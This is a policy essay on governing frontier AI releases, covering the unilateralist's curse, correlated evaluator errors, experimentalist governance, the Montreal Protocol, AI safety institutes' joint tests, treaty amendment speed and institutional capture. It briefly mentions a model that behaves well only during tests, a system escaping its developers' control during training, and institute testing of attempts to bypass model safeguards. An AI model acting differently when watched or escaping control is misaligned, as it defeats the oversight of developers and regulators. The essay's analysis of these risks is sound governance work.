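Even without a central body, each agent can compensate by asking for stronger evidence before acting, since its own opinion matters only when it is the most optimistic. In the five-authority example, each would have to cut its rate of wrongful approvals from 10% to about 2% to match a single body. Agents can also take a majority vote, which came close to the best possible result in simulations by Bostrom and colleagues. Obeying existing law also works if the law covers everyone who could act. But if each developer defers to its own country's law, the curse reappears among countries,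 and the most optimistic country decides.

Coordination of this kind can be informal. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference settled on guidelines the following February. This is encouraging because the group was large, but its members shared a country and a profession, and AI companies in rival countries have much less in common.

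The same curse applies to vetoes, where the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example. A veto's effect on AI safety depends on the default. If a model needs the body's permission, vetoes make the body cautious. But suppose developers may release a model unless the central body stops them, and any of its five members can veto the order to stop. A dangerous model then stays off the market only if all five judge it correctly, so it gets out 41% of the time, as often as it would with five separate approvals.

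*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that history has many examples of people who did good by acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of deferring to the group might not have improved the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had let other people with access to them decide. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have helped mainly because societies used to be too deferential. AI developers do not obviously defer too much, since they have strong commercial reasons to release their systems.

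### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures so far assume that the authorities err independently. Suppose instead that all five always follow the report of the same outside evaluator, which misses the danger with probability 0.1. They now approve or refuse together, so the dangerous model gets out 10% of the time under every rule in the table. That is down from 41% under the rule that one approval is enough, but it is 10,000 times the earlier risk under the rule that all five must approve.

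A little dependence is enough to do most of the damage. Let r be the probability that the five copy a shared report, and suppose that otherwise they judge independently. If all must approve, the chance of a dangerous release is

0.1r + 0.00001(1 − r).

At r = 0.01, the failure rate is about 0.1%, a hundred times the rate under full independence. Anyone who promises a failure rate of one in 100,000 from five national checks is therefore claiming that the checks are almost fully independent.

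Such a claim is doubtful for AI because the authorities would hire from the same small pool of experts and depend on the same developers for access and information. The network of AI safety institutes also works on shared testing methods. These probably make each institute better at its job, but they also make all of them more likely to miss the same thing. For example, a system that behaved well only during tests could fool all five.

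A central body always has this problem, because if its evaluator misses the danger, no other authority can refuse the model. It can try to add a second internal check by requiring two teams to approve each model. If the teams erred independently, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 10% to 1%, while wrongful refusals would rise from 10% to 19%. But the same managers would hire and train both teams. If the teams shared a judgement half the time, the chance of a dangerous release would be 5.5%.

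Adding more checks does not fully solve the problem either. Sah (1991) discusses an engineering theorem that a completely reliable system can be built from unreliable parts, and notes that this requires an infinite number of them. Separate authorities still have an advantage even if they share an evaluator today, because any of them can hire a different one without asking the others.

### Do votes like these decide releases?

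In most countries, the developer decides whether to release an AI model. Few releases depend on anything like a vote among five authorities. A model also usually has one owner, so there are not five independent chances for it to get out.

This objection is correct about particular AI models, but several companies often reach similar abilities at about the same time. Suppose that five developers can each build a system with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is again 41%, even though no authority votes. The real figure could well be higher, because these developers have money at stake and the agents in the philosophers' model do not.

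How people get access to the model also matters. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them, so a release in one country makes the model available everywhere. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can limit access by country and withdraw the model when problems appear. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when people can undo an action. It still remains, because a criminal group may need access in only one country and only for a short time.

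A better objection is that the error rates change with the number of approvals required. If one approval is enough, developers will take a model to the most lenient authority. If all five must approve, each authority may check less carefully because it trusts the other four. Less careful checking would have to raise error rates a great deal to change how the systems rank at stopping dangerous models. Even if each authority's error rate rose from 10% to 50%, all five would wrongly approve a dangerous model only about 3% of the time, provided their errors remained independent.

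The approval model leaves out harm that occurs before release. A thief can steal an AI system's weights while the company is still testing it, or the system can escape its developers' control during training. Neither five national authorities nor one central body would prevent either harm by voting on releases, so containment also needs duties that apply during development.

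## How separate institutions can experiment and learn

If five national authorities each test AI models in their own way, one may find a method that the other four can copy. A single body with a single method has nothing to compare it with. This is one of the main arguments for keeping several institutions, and it does not require every authority to be competent, because the others can also learn from a method that fails.

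Separate institutions learn from a failure only if somebody notices it, works out why it happened and changes the rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom asked when people who share a problem do this without a central authority. The legal scholar Charles Sabel and several co-authors asked how to organize this kind of learning deliberately.

### Ostrom's case for many centres

Field studies and laboratory experiments show that many small and medium-sized groups cooperate to look after a shared resource. Many economists nonetheless think that only an enforceable global treaty can slow climate change, because countries will otherwise free-ride on each other's emissions cuts. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009) lists the assumptions behind this view: everybody knows the payoffs, everybody decides independently, nobody communicates and no authority enforces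 promises. Game theory predicts no cooperation under these assumptions.

Ostrom's other evidence comes from American cities. She and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods, and never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to citizens. In 80 metropolitan areas, they rarely found two departments providing the same service to the same people. These findings count against the view, held by many scholars in the 1950s, that a metropolitan area with dozens of overlapping local governments must be chaotic.

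Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, attaches several conditions to this optimism. People often take costly action without waiting for an authority when they

- understand the problem and know who else is involved;
- can build trust and return each other's cooperation;
- believe that most of the others are complying.

Small units also need information networks to link them. Her polycentric system includes some larger units too, which deal with non-contributors and local tyrants and pay for major scientific work. She considers an international climate treaty a vital missing step, and objects only to waiting for it.

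Ostrom also names five ways in which many separate climate efforts can go wrong. Production can move to places with weaker rules (leakage). Inconsistent rules can leave the market for a new clean technology too small to justify the investment. Certifiers can be incompetent, and in one study of 93 emission-cutting projects, most of the consultants lacked the knowledge to approve them. Firms can game the system. Some refrigerant manufacturers earned almost twice as much from credits for destroying a by-product as from selling the refrigerants, and some seem to have made the by-product mainly to collect the credits. Some countries and firms can also free-ride. She replies that a global treaty would have some of these problems too.

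Her evidence supports separate efforts on everyday AI safety better than it supports relying on them for the worst risks. One reason she expects local action is that it often brings local benefits, as when a family insulates its house and saves on heating. An AI company similarly gains by fixing a model that leaks its customers' data, but it gains much less by preventing a pandemic that would mostly harm people elsewhere. The condition about trust is also hard to meet, because rival developers keep their most advanced work secret and cannot easily see whether the others are complying.

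### The experimentalist cycle

Ostrom's units can choose whether to learn from each other, but Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin describe a system that requires it, which they call experimentalist governance. Their *Learning from Difference* (2007) traces it through European Union policy on electricity, medicines, water and many other subjects. *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) defines it by four steps, which might look like this for AI.

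1. **Provisional goals.** Central and local bodies, together with outside groups, agree on a broad goal and a way to measure progress. Governments might agree that no released model should give an amateur substantial help with a cyberattack, and choose a first set of test tasks.
2. **Local discretion.** Each unit pursues the goal as it sees fit. One country might license developers, another might make them liable for damage, and a third might test the models itself.
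3. **Reporting and peer review.** In return for this freedom, each unit must report its results regularly and defend them before others who are trying different methods.
4. **Revision.** The participants change the goals, the measures and their own procedures in the light of the review. If models pass every test task and still help attackers, the tasks have to change.

The third step replaces ordinary supervision, in which a supervisor checks whether a subordinate followed the rule. That works only if the supervisor knows the right rule. When nobody knows it, Sabel and Zeitlin want each unit to explain its choices to people who know enough to challenge them. A country could depart from the common guidance and still satisfy its peers if it had a good reason.

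De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, contrast experimentalist governance with Ostrom's successful commons, where the organizational centre virtually disappears and much of the local knowledge stays unspoken. An experimentalist system needs a centre to pool information and organize the reviews. Without one, institutions can try many approaches and learn very little from them. AI governance already has many approaches. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, point to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and report that firms are unsure which to follow.

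Sabel and Zeitlin set only two conditions for the cycle to be possible. Policymakers must recognize that they do not know how to reach their goals, and no actor can have the power to impose a solution alone. Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition. The second holds among governments, though within a country a single company may decide how to test and release its own model.

None of this shows that the cycle produces better policy. Sabel and Zeitlin describe how European institutions were designed to work, and acknowledge that the available evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of how well the institutions worked. De Burca and colleagues also decline to judge the successes and failures of the global cases.

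### Why the cycle needs a threat

A government can easily defeat peer review by ignoring the recommendations, sending a junior official with nothing to report, or choosing figures that make it look good. Sabel and Zeitlin therefore add a penalty default, an outcome that takes effect if the parties fail to cooperate and that all of them would like less than a compromise.

The idea comes from contract law. Suppose a seller delivers a machine part late and the buyer loses a fortune because the whole factory depended on it. If the law makes the seller pay only for foreseeable losses, a buyer with unusual risks has a reason to mention them before signing. Many sellers might agree to full liability if asked, but the rule that is harsher on buyers gets them to disclose information they would otherwise keep to themselves.

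The EU used such a threat in the electricity sector. From 1998, regulators, ministries, companies and consumer groups met twice a year in the Florence Forum to work out rules for cross-border trade in power. When the talks stalled, the European Commission threatened to use its powers under competition law. Competition law works case by case and after the fact, so it could not have produced the detailed rules the market needed. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, the threat worked because everyone in the talks, including the obstructive companies, expected to do worse under competition law.

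If the default is bad for everyone, the authority threatening it may also be reluctant to impose it, and the parties may guess that it is reluctant. Sabel and Zeitlin do not fully resolve this problem. The Commission could at least apply competition law to one company at a time, but a threat to halt all frontier AI development if talks failed would be much harder to believe.

The threat can also come from customers. When governments failed to agree on a forestry convention, private groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council in the early 1990s to certify sustainable timber, and industry set up rival schemes. Retailers and government purchasers then publicly compared the schemes. The industry schemes raised their standards and the Council made its certification cheaper and more practical, although the schemes still differed on key issues. This is probably the best example in this literature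 of separate institutions learning without a treaty, but it depended on large buyers who could take their business elsewhere. Buyers of AI can also switch suppliers over reliability or privacy, but they have less reason to reject a cheap, capable model because it might help a stranger build a weapon.

### The Montreal Protocol from the inside

The most detailed international example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Sabel and the political scientist David Victor analyse in Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?* They think climate diplomats copied the wrong part of the protocol, creating another global treaty with binding targets but leaving out the machinery for finding alternatives.

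The founders of the ozone regime accepted that the ozone layer was under threat and that a first step was to halve the use of the main gases by 1998, but they had not agreed on how large the danger was, whether industry could find substitutes in time, or whether half was the right target.

Separate committees investigated substitutes for the gases in each industrial sector, such as refrigerants, solvents, plastic foams and fire extinguishers. Each committee brought together regulators and the firms that made or used the gases. Its working groups visited plants, ran pilot projects and checked whether a substitute worked in a complete system at a reasonable cost, since a chemical that cooled well in the laboratory could still ruin the compressor.

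When a search failed, the committees and the bodies above them could authorize exemptions for essential uses or extend a deadline. The best-known case is asthma inhalers, which used ozone-depleting gases to propel the medicine. A sudden ban would have endangered patients, so the committee consulted doctors, drug companies and device makers country by country. Once several firms had invented safe alternatives, it gave notice that the old inhalers would be banned. This benefited firms that had invested in the new technology and put those that had waited at risk of losing their market.

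Expert panels reassessed the controls every four years. The meeting of the parties could then adjust the schedule or add new substances through a light amendment procedure. Sabel and Victor point out that the parties also relaxed the rules when a problem proved harder than expected, though from a distance the rules seem only to have become stricter. A multilateral fund paid essentially all the compliance costs of developing countries, but they had to draw up phase-out plans for each sector to receive the money.

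The protocol also had a penalty default. It restricted trade in the controlled gases with countries that had not joined. Powerful governments also threatened trade sanctions against countries that undermined it, first Russia and later others, including India and China. Firms feared for their reputations, and DuPont, the most prominent producer, broke with the rest of the industry and called for a phase-out.

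The regime achieved its main goal. *Governing the Invisible Commons*, by Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, reports a rapid fall in the production and use of ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect ozone levels to return to normal towards the end of this century. It is less certain how much of the credit belongs to the committees. In *We Need Political, Not Technological, Innovation*, Battistoni argues that ozone was an easy case because only a few manufacturers made the gases and the main ones could profit more from the substitutes. World production of chlorofluorocarbons, the main group of these gases, was worth about $2.2 billion in 1987, while the oil and gas industry earned about $2.5 trillion in 2019.

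Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so a single committee could include all of them. It resembles oil in how much producers depend on the risky product. DuPont could give up chlorofluorocarbons and still be a chemical company, but for several AI developers the risky product is the whole business, and nobody has a safe substitute to offer them.

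### Many experiments under one treaty

Montreal's success can't be credited to decentralization alone, because the regime operated under one treaty with one list of controlled gases, and the meeting of its parties could change the obligations. Within that framework, factories and national offices did most of the practical work, and the secretariat had only six to eight programme officers. De Burca and colleagues call the regime highly decentralized.

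The protocol let firms choose how to replace a gas, but not whether to phase it out. The common deadline helped make the experiments worth running, since a firm had little reason to pay for a substitute if its competitors could use the old gas forever. The protocol also made the results comparable, because everybody reported on the same substances and the same committee judged the alternatives.

The number of experiments can vary independently of the number of institutions, because a central body can permit many methods and separate bodies can all copy the same one. The Paris Agreement lets every country set its own target, but Sabel and Victor argue in *Fixing the Climate* that its rules prevent the intrusive review that learning requires. The agreement also collects information by country, although engineers solve problems by sector, such as steel or shipping. Sabel and Victor describe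 the agreement as at best an umbrella for experiments that happen elsewhere.

This weakens the argument that AI governance must stay fragmented to learn. A defender of fragmentation can still reply that a central body may shut down experiments it dislikes, whereas nobody in a fragmented system can shut down all of them. A central body's mandate also limits what it looks for. The Montreal Protocol's committees were searching for gases that spared the ozone layer, and hydrofluorocarbons passed that test even though they warm the climate.

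### What the AI safety institutes learned from joint tests

The network of AI safety institutes ran three joint tests between late 2024 and mid-2025, which are AI's nearest equivalent to a peer review.

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. The teams tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They reported that seemingly minor differences in method, and in how each team optimized the model to run, could change the results.

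Singapore's institute led the second exercise, which the network completed in February 2025. Teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and a language model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge varied by language. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, more careful testing of the judge's instructions and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

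The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. This time the participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores.

The results were comparable enough for the institutes to learn about testing, but they were a weak basis for conclusions about the models. If two teams run nominally the same test on the same model and get different scores, at least one team's written method left out something that affects the score. A single institute might never have noticed the omission. In the second exercise, the language, the translation and the reviewers changed together. If a model gave more harmful answers in Telugu than in French, its safeguards could have been weaker in Telugu, or the Telugu reviewers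 could have been stricter. To separate these explanations, several teams would have to score the same answers and then change one thing at a time.

The exercises also compared tests, not policies. Governments cannot learn from them whether licensing works better than liability, because no institute was trying out either. There was also no penalty default, so an institute that skipped a round or later ignored the recommendations lost little.

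### When one error is too many

Mistakes were tolerable in all of these examples. If a Montreal committee wrongly granted an exemption, a factory released some more gas, and the parties could end the exemption later. The strongest objection to experimenting with frontier AI is that some mistakes cannot be corrected. If a country tries a lax policy on models that could help someone make a dangerous virus, everyone else may learn that the policy was a mistake only after the virus has spread.

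De Burca and colleagues concede much of this. They expect experimentalist governance to do badly where the parties are in serious conflict over who gains and who loses, no penalty default is available, and the costs of a poor response are "high and irreversible". The first two conditions plausibly hold between the United States and China, and the third holds by definition for the worst AI risks.

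Rare disasters are also hard to learn from. If regulators rely only on the record of past releases, they need about 3,000 in a row without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that releasing a certain kind of model causes one less than once in 1,000 releases. If the true risk is one in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those 3,000 releases will cause a catastrophe.

Defenders of experimentation reply that people can learn from events smaller than catastrophes. A model may help a tester with part of an attack in a sealed environment, or one safeguard may fail while another holds. Such near misses are far more common, so evidence builds up faster.

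This reply is right, but regulators also need to know what share of near misses turn into catastrophes. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 releases lead to a near miss. If one near miss in 20 turns into a catastrophe, the risk is one catastrophe per 1,000 releases. If only one in 2,000 does, the risk is one per 100,000. Regulators cannot find this share by counting near misses. They have to estimate it from an understanding of how the safeguards work and whether they could all fail for the same reason.

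Near misses are more useful for comparing policies. If country A reports five near misses per 1,000 releases and country B reports 20, A's policy is probably safer, provided that near misses are about equally dangerous in both countries and B isn't just reporting more honestly. The country that hides the most near misses could look safest unless countries share a definition and there is some check on their reports.

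Small-scale tests have a similar weakness, because a weaker model in a sealed environment may behave differently from a stronger one with internet access. Institutions can reduce this problem by raising the stakes gradually, for example by giving a model to a few hundred users before releasing it to millions. This works only as long as the developer has not published the weights.

How cautious a government should be also depends on what happens if it waits. Ostrom warned that doing nothing about climate change until there is a treaty maximizes the risk for everyone. Companies already release frontier models under different national rules, so if governments refused to experiment, different rules would still be tried, but fewer people would record the results.

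The objection is much weaker against experiments with test methods, incident reports and evaluation standards, because an institute that chooses a poor format for incident reports can replace it the next year. It is strongest against letting each country decide whether to release a model that might cause a catastrophe. A treaty could follow the Montreal Protocol by setting a common limit on release and letting members choose how to meet it. Members would still have to agree on that limit before seeing the disaster it was meant to prevent.

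## How quickly each arrangement can change its rules

A shared limit on releasing AI models would need regular revision, because developers change how they build models and testers discover new dangers. How long a revision takes depends largely on whose consent it needs. The same organization can update its technical rules within two years but take decades to change who sits on its board.

### Ratification and silence

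Under the traditional procedure, governments agree on an amendment and then each ratifies it at home, often through its parliament. The amendment takes effect once a set share of them, usually two thirds, have ratified it.

On 1 October 1999, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, approved an amendment that would enlarge its Board of Governors. By June 2025, only 68 of the 120 states needed had accepted it, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The United States, China and Russia had not. Four states had accepted the amendment in the two years since the previous report. At that pace, the remaining 52 acceptances would take 26 years, and the number needed rises as new members join.

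The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has had similar trouble amending its founding treaty. An amendment that enlarged the IMO's governing Council took from November 1993 to November 2002 to enter into force, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Another, adopted in December 2021, was still not in force in July 2026.

The IMO once used the same procedure for technical rules on ship safety. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. The next convention, in 1974, reversed the default, according to the IMO's *Conventions* page. An amendment to most of the technical annexes now takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of governments object, or governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. This procedure, called tacit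 acceptance, usually takes 18 to 24 months. One set of amendments, adopted on 5 June 2003, was in force by 1 July 2004.

Tacit acceptance works because a government that does nothing counts as agreeing. The tonnage rule still protects the states with the most at stake. An AI treaty could similarly weight objections by each country's share of computing power, though the United States might then be able to block a change alone.

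### Changing a technical list

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the technical annexes to be changed faster than the main text. An amendment to the main text takes effect only if no state votes against it and every state that votes for it then ratifies it. For a change to the annexes, the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified of its approval.

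States first used this route to change the list of chemicals after a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals on 16 October, and the Council recommended the change 90 days later. Without an objection, it could have taken effect about a year after the proposal. One state objected, so the decision passed to the annual conference of members, which adopted the change on 27 November 2019, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) by the OPCW, the organization that administers the convention. The change entered into force on 7 June 2020, according to Wilson (2020), in *94nd session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. That was 20 months after the proposal and 27 months after the attack.

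Russia's objection delayed the change by about eight months. Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reports that Russia initially opposed the proposal and changed its position once the other states accepted its own proposal to list further chemicals. Russia could delay the change and win a concession, but it could not veto the change, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.

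The Chemical Weapons Convention had a fairly quick procedure for changing its list of chemicals, but members did not use it for years after the convention took effect in 1997. The list omitted the Novichok agents that the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War, so it was out of date from the start. The omission did less harm than it might have, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Listing a chemical adds duties to declare it and admit inspectors. An AI treaty could similarly combine a general ban on releasing models that give substantial help with mass killing with a list of tests that members can change more easily.

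### An optional supplement

In 1991, inspectors confirmed that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme at sites it had not declared. Diamond's *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States* describes how the IAEA responded. In January 1996, it began using environmental sampling and no-notice inspections at declared facilities, which required no new legal authority. It did need new authority for broader access, including short-notice visits to undeclared sites, so in May 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol that each state could adopt separately.

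By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. This is high participation for such demanding duties, but it took 28 years, and the states that stay out may be the ones that most need inspecting. A US official predicted in 1997 that states with something to hide would face heavy pressure to sign but fear getting caught if they did. Refusing to sign can therefore be a warning sign, though a weak one, because states also refuse for other reasons. The disarmament project Hiroshima for Peace quotes the objection that states without nuclear weapons should not have to accept more duties while the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

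Even a minor update can take decades if each state has to agree to it separately. In 2005, the IAEA's Board revised a standard text that exempts states with very little nuclear material from most inspections. Thirteen states still used the old text in June 2025, and the agency says it can no longer draw any conclusion about whether they comply.

| Change | Adopted | In force | Delay after adoption |
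|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA board (ratification) | October 1999 | Not by June 2025 | More than 25 years |
| IMO Council (ratification) | November 1993 | November 2002 | 9 years |
| Ship safety rules (tacit acceptance) | June 2003 | July 2004 | 13 months |
| List of chemicals (simplified procedure) | November 2019 | June 2020 | 6 months |
| Additional Protocol (each state opts in) | May 1997 | 144 of 191 states by June 2025 | 28 years and incomplete |

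The table leaves out the time states spent negotiating each change before adopting it, as well as delays in national law. For instance, the new list of chemicals did not come into force for Canada until 5 February 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021).

### How far AI could move in the meantime

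If a measured AI ability doubles every d months and a rule revision takes T months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before the new rule applies. The chemical revision took 20 months from proposal to entry into force. In that time, an ability that doubles every six months grows about tenfold, and one that doubles every year roughly triples. A ratification that takes nine years is far too slow at either rate.

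Some rules go out of date more slowly than others. A threshold based on the computing power used in training needs revision whenever developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. A threshold based on what a model can help an amateur do lasts longer, although the tests for it may need updating sooner. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can change that number without reopening the whole law.

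### Do fragmented systems adapt faster?

Cihon and colleagues expect small, informal groups of like-minded states to respond faster than a central institution. They add that negotiations over new technologies tend to take longer when a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments, and that both are true of AI.

National governments can move quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August, four months later. The final version was narrower than the draft and left out systems that companies did not offer to the public.

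The EU is harder to classify because it is one of many rule-makers but also a central authority over 27 countries. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The Commission proposed a package of changes, known as the AI Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The process took just over eight months, even though a dispute about product safety rules delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April. The EU could act this fast because a qualified majority of governments and the European Parliament can amend such a law without ratification by national parliaments. So a central body can change its rules quickly if its members have given up their individual vetoes.

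For the world as a whole, it also matters whether we time the first country to change its rules or the last. Suppose that five governments each take 12 months on average to adopt a new safeguard, and that each is equally likely to act in any month, however long it has already waited. If they act independently, the first adopts the safeguard after 2.4 months on average. The last takes

12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 27 months.

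Tacit acceptance takes 18 to 24 months, which is much longer than the first of these governments needs but shorter than the last one needs. Separate institutions are therefore better for trying something and letting others copy it. For containment, where one lax country can expose the rest, the date of the last adoption matters more, and a central body with a good amendment procedure could well be faster. In practice, governments also watch each other, so a successful first attempt could shorten the wait for the others, though competition for AI companies could lengthen it.

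### Fast changes that may not be improvements

The Omnibus mostly postponed deadlines. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, would have applied from 2 August 2026. National Law Review (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027. The corresponding duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, move to August 2028. The Official Journal published the final text nine days before the original deadline, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) calls the very last minute.

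The Commission had a reasonable argument for the delay, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. But the duties had never applied, so nobody could have learned from experience that they were too strict or ineffective. The same law also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. These are mostly not rules about frontier risk, so the episode is better evidence of how fast the EU can change its rules than of how well it would handle a dangerous model.

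Speed also makes it easier to undo a good rule. The United States issued controls on model weights in January 2025, and the next administration dropped them. The Montreal Protocol's parties could also relax their controls quickly, but they had regular scientific and technical reviews to consult before doing so.

A treaty can guard against hasty weakening by making its rules easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, a stricter testing rule could take effect unless a third of the members object, while a looser one would need a two-thirds vote in favour. But governments might refuse to join on those terms.

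### Strict rules or many members

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that many treaties ask for little, so the fact that states comply with most treaties does not show that treaties rarely need enforcement. A deeper agreement usually gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement, which makes membership less attractive.

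*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) considers how to build a deep agreement that eventually has many members. If the most reluctant states help write the first version, they will weaken it. A small group of committed states can instead set strict rules and admit others once they are willing to accept those rules. The risk for AI is that a country with a leading developer may stay outside for too long.

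In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Michael Gilligan (2004) questions whether an agreement must weaken its commitments to gain more members. He points out that the usual argument assumes every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant state can join with a modest commitment, and the others need not lower theirs.

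Suppose two countries would accept a rule requiring 12 weeks of safety testing before a release, three would accept at most 6 weeks, and five would accept at most 2. Countries outside the agreement do no testing.

| Agreement | Members | Total weeks across countries | Shortest test among all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks for everyone | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| 6 weeks for everyone | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 weeks for everyone | 10 | 20 | 2 |
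| Each country's own maximum | 10 | 52 | 2 |

With different duties, all ten countries join and total testing is higher than under any common rule. Gilligan's solution works well if each week of testing adds to a shared stock of knowledge. For a weakest-link problem, it does no better than a common rule of 2 weeks, because a developer in the least demanding country still faces only 2 weeks of testing. That gap hardly matters if only the two strictest countries have frontier developers. But if a frontier developer is in a country that accepts only 2 weeks, the agreement leaves the main danger in place.

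The example also treats each country's maximum as fixed. A government might accept 12 weeks only if its main rival does the same, in which case a lighter duty for the rival would also reduce what that government accepts. Giving countries different duties can also cause lasting resentment. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons but exempts the five recognized nuclear powers, which helps explain the objections to the Additional Protocol.

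### When a bad institution survives

Lock-in is the danger that a badly designed central body survives and blocks a better one. The two slowest amendments in the first table are a warning because both concern seats on a governing board. States that already have seats may see little reason to reduce their own influence, and states that would gain from a reform cannot impose it. A body could therefore keep its technical rules up to date for decades while the wrong governments control its board.

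Cihon and colleagues worry that an ineffective body could persist and become a "blockade against better efforts." A government that dislikes strict limits can support the weak body and argue that a second one would only duplicate its work.

Fragmentation does not prevent lock-in, because a design can persist when institutions copy it from each other. The same paper traces the use of targets and timetables from a treaty on cross-border air pollution to the Montreal Protocol, then to Kyoto and most national pledges under the Paris Agreement. States can sometimes escape a bad design within a central organization. When amendments to the 1960 safety convention stalled, IMO members wrote the 1974 convention, which included those amendments and had a better amendment procedure.

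How much lock-in should worry us depends on what would happen without the central body. In an illustration with invented values, a well-designed body is worth 10, a badly designed one 2, and the present patchwork 4. If the founders have a probability q of getting the design right and nobody can repair a bad one, creating the body is worth 10q + 2(1 − q), which is better than keeping the patchwork forever if q is above 25%. But if the patchwork has a 30% chance of giving way to a well-designed body later, waiting is worth 5.8, and creating the body now is better only if q is above 47.5%.

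Acting early is less risky if members can repair a bad body later. If they have a one in four chance of turning it into a good one, the bad outcome is worth 4 on average, and the required q falls to 30%. These figures leave out the harm frontier AI might do while everyone waits for a better design, and that harm could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

Founders can improve the chance of repair by allowing changes to the board without near-universal ratification. They can also add a sunset clause, which ends the body's mandate after, say, ten years unless members renew it. Deadlock would then no longer preserve the existing design, but a state that wants no limits at all would only have to refuse to agree when the mandate came up for renewal.

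## How companies and states can capture one body or many

An institution is captured when an interest it was meant to constrain or treat impartially gains control of it. That interest may be a company, a government or a circle of experts who all think alike. A government or company that dislikes an institution's limits on AI can take control of its decisions instead of abolishing it.

A regulator can listen to developers without being captured. If a company shows that a safety test measures nothing useful, the regulator should drop the test. To outsiders, dropping it can look the same as giving in to pressure, which makes capture hard to prove.

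### Five routes to control

An outside interest can choose the people who run a body, pay for its work, supply its information, hire its technical staff or decide which questions it takes up.

Appointments matter most when a single person heads a single body. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get his job back. If ten national institutes had shared the work, the United States would have had to remove nine directors in other countries. But a government can easily put a compliant director in charge of its own institute, because no other country has a say.

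A funder has power over an institution if it can stop paying. A central body could charge every developer a compulsory fee, based for example on its computing power, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its funding. A powerful state could still refuse to pay its share. In a fragmented system, small institutes depend on one government's annual budget, and private evaluators depend on fees from their clients. Banks had similar power over credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, because they paid the agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch to one that gave higher ratings.

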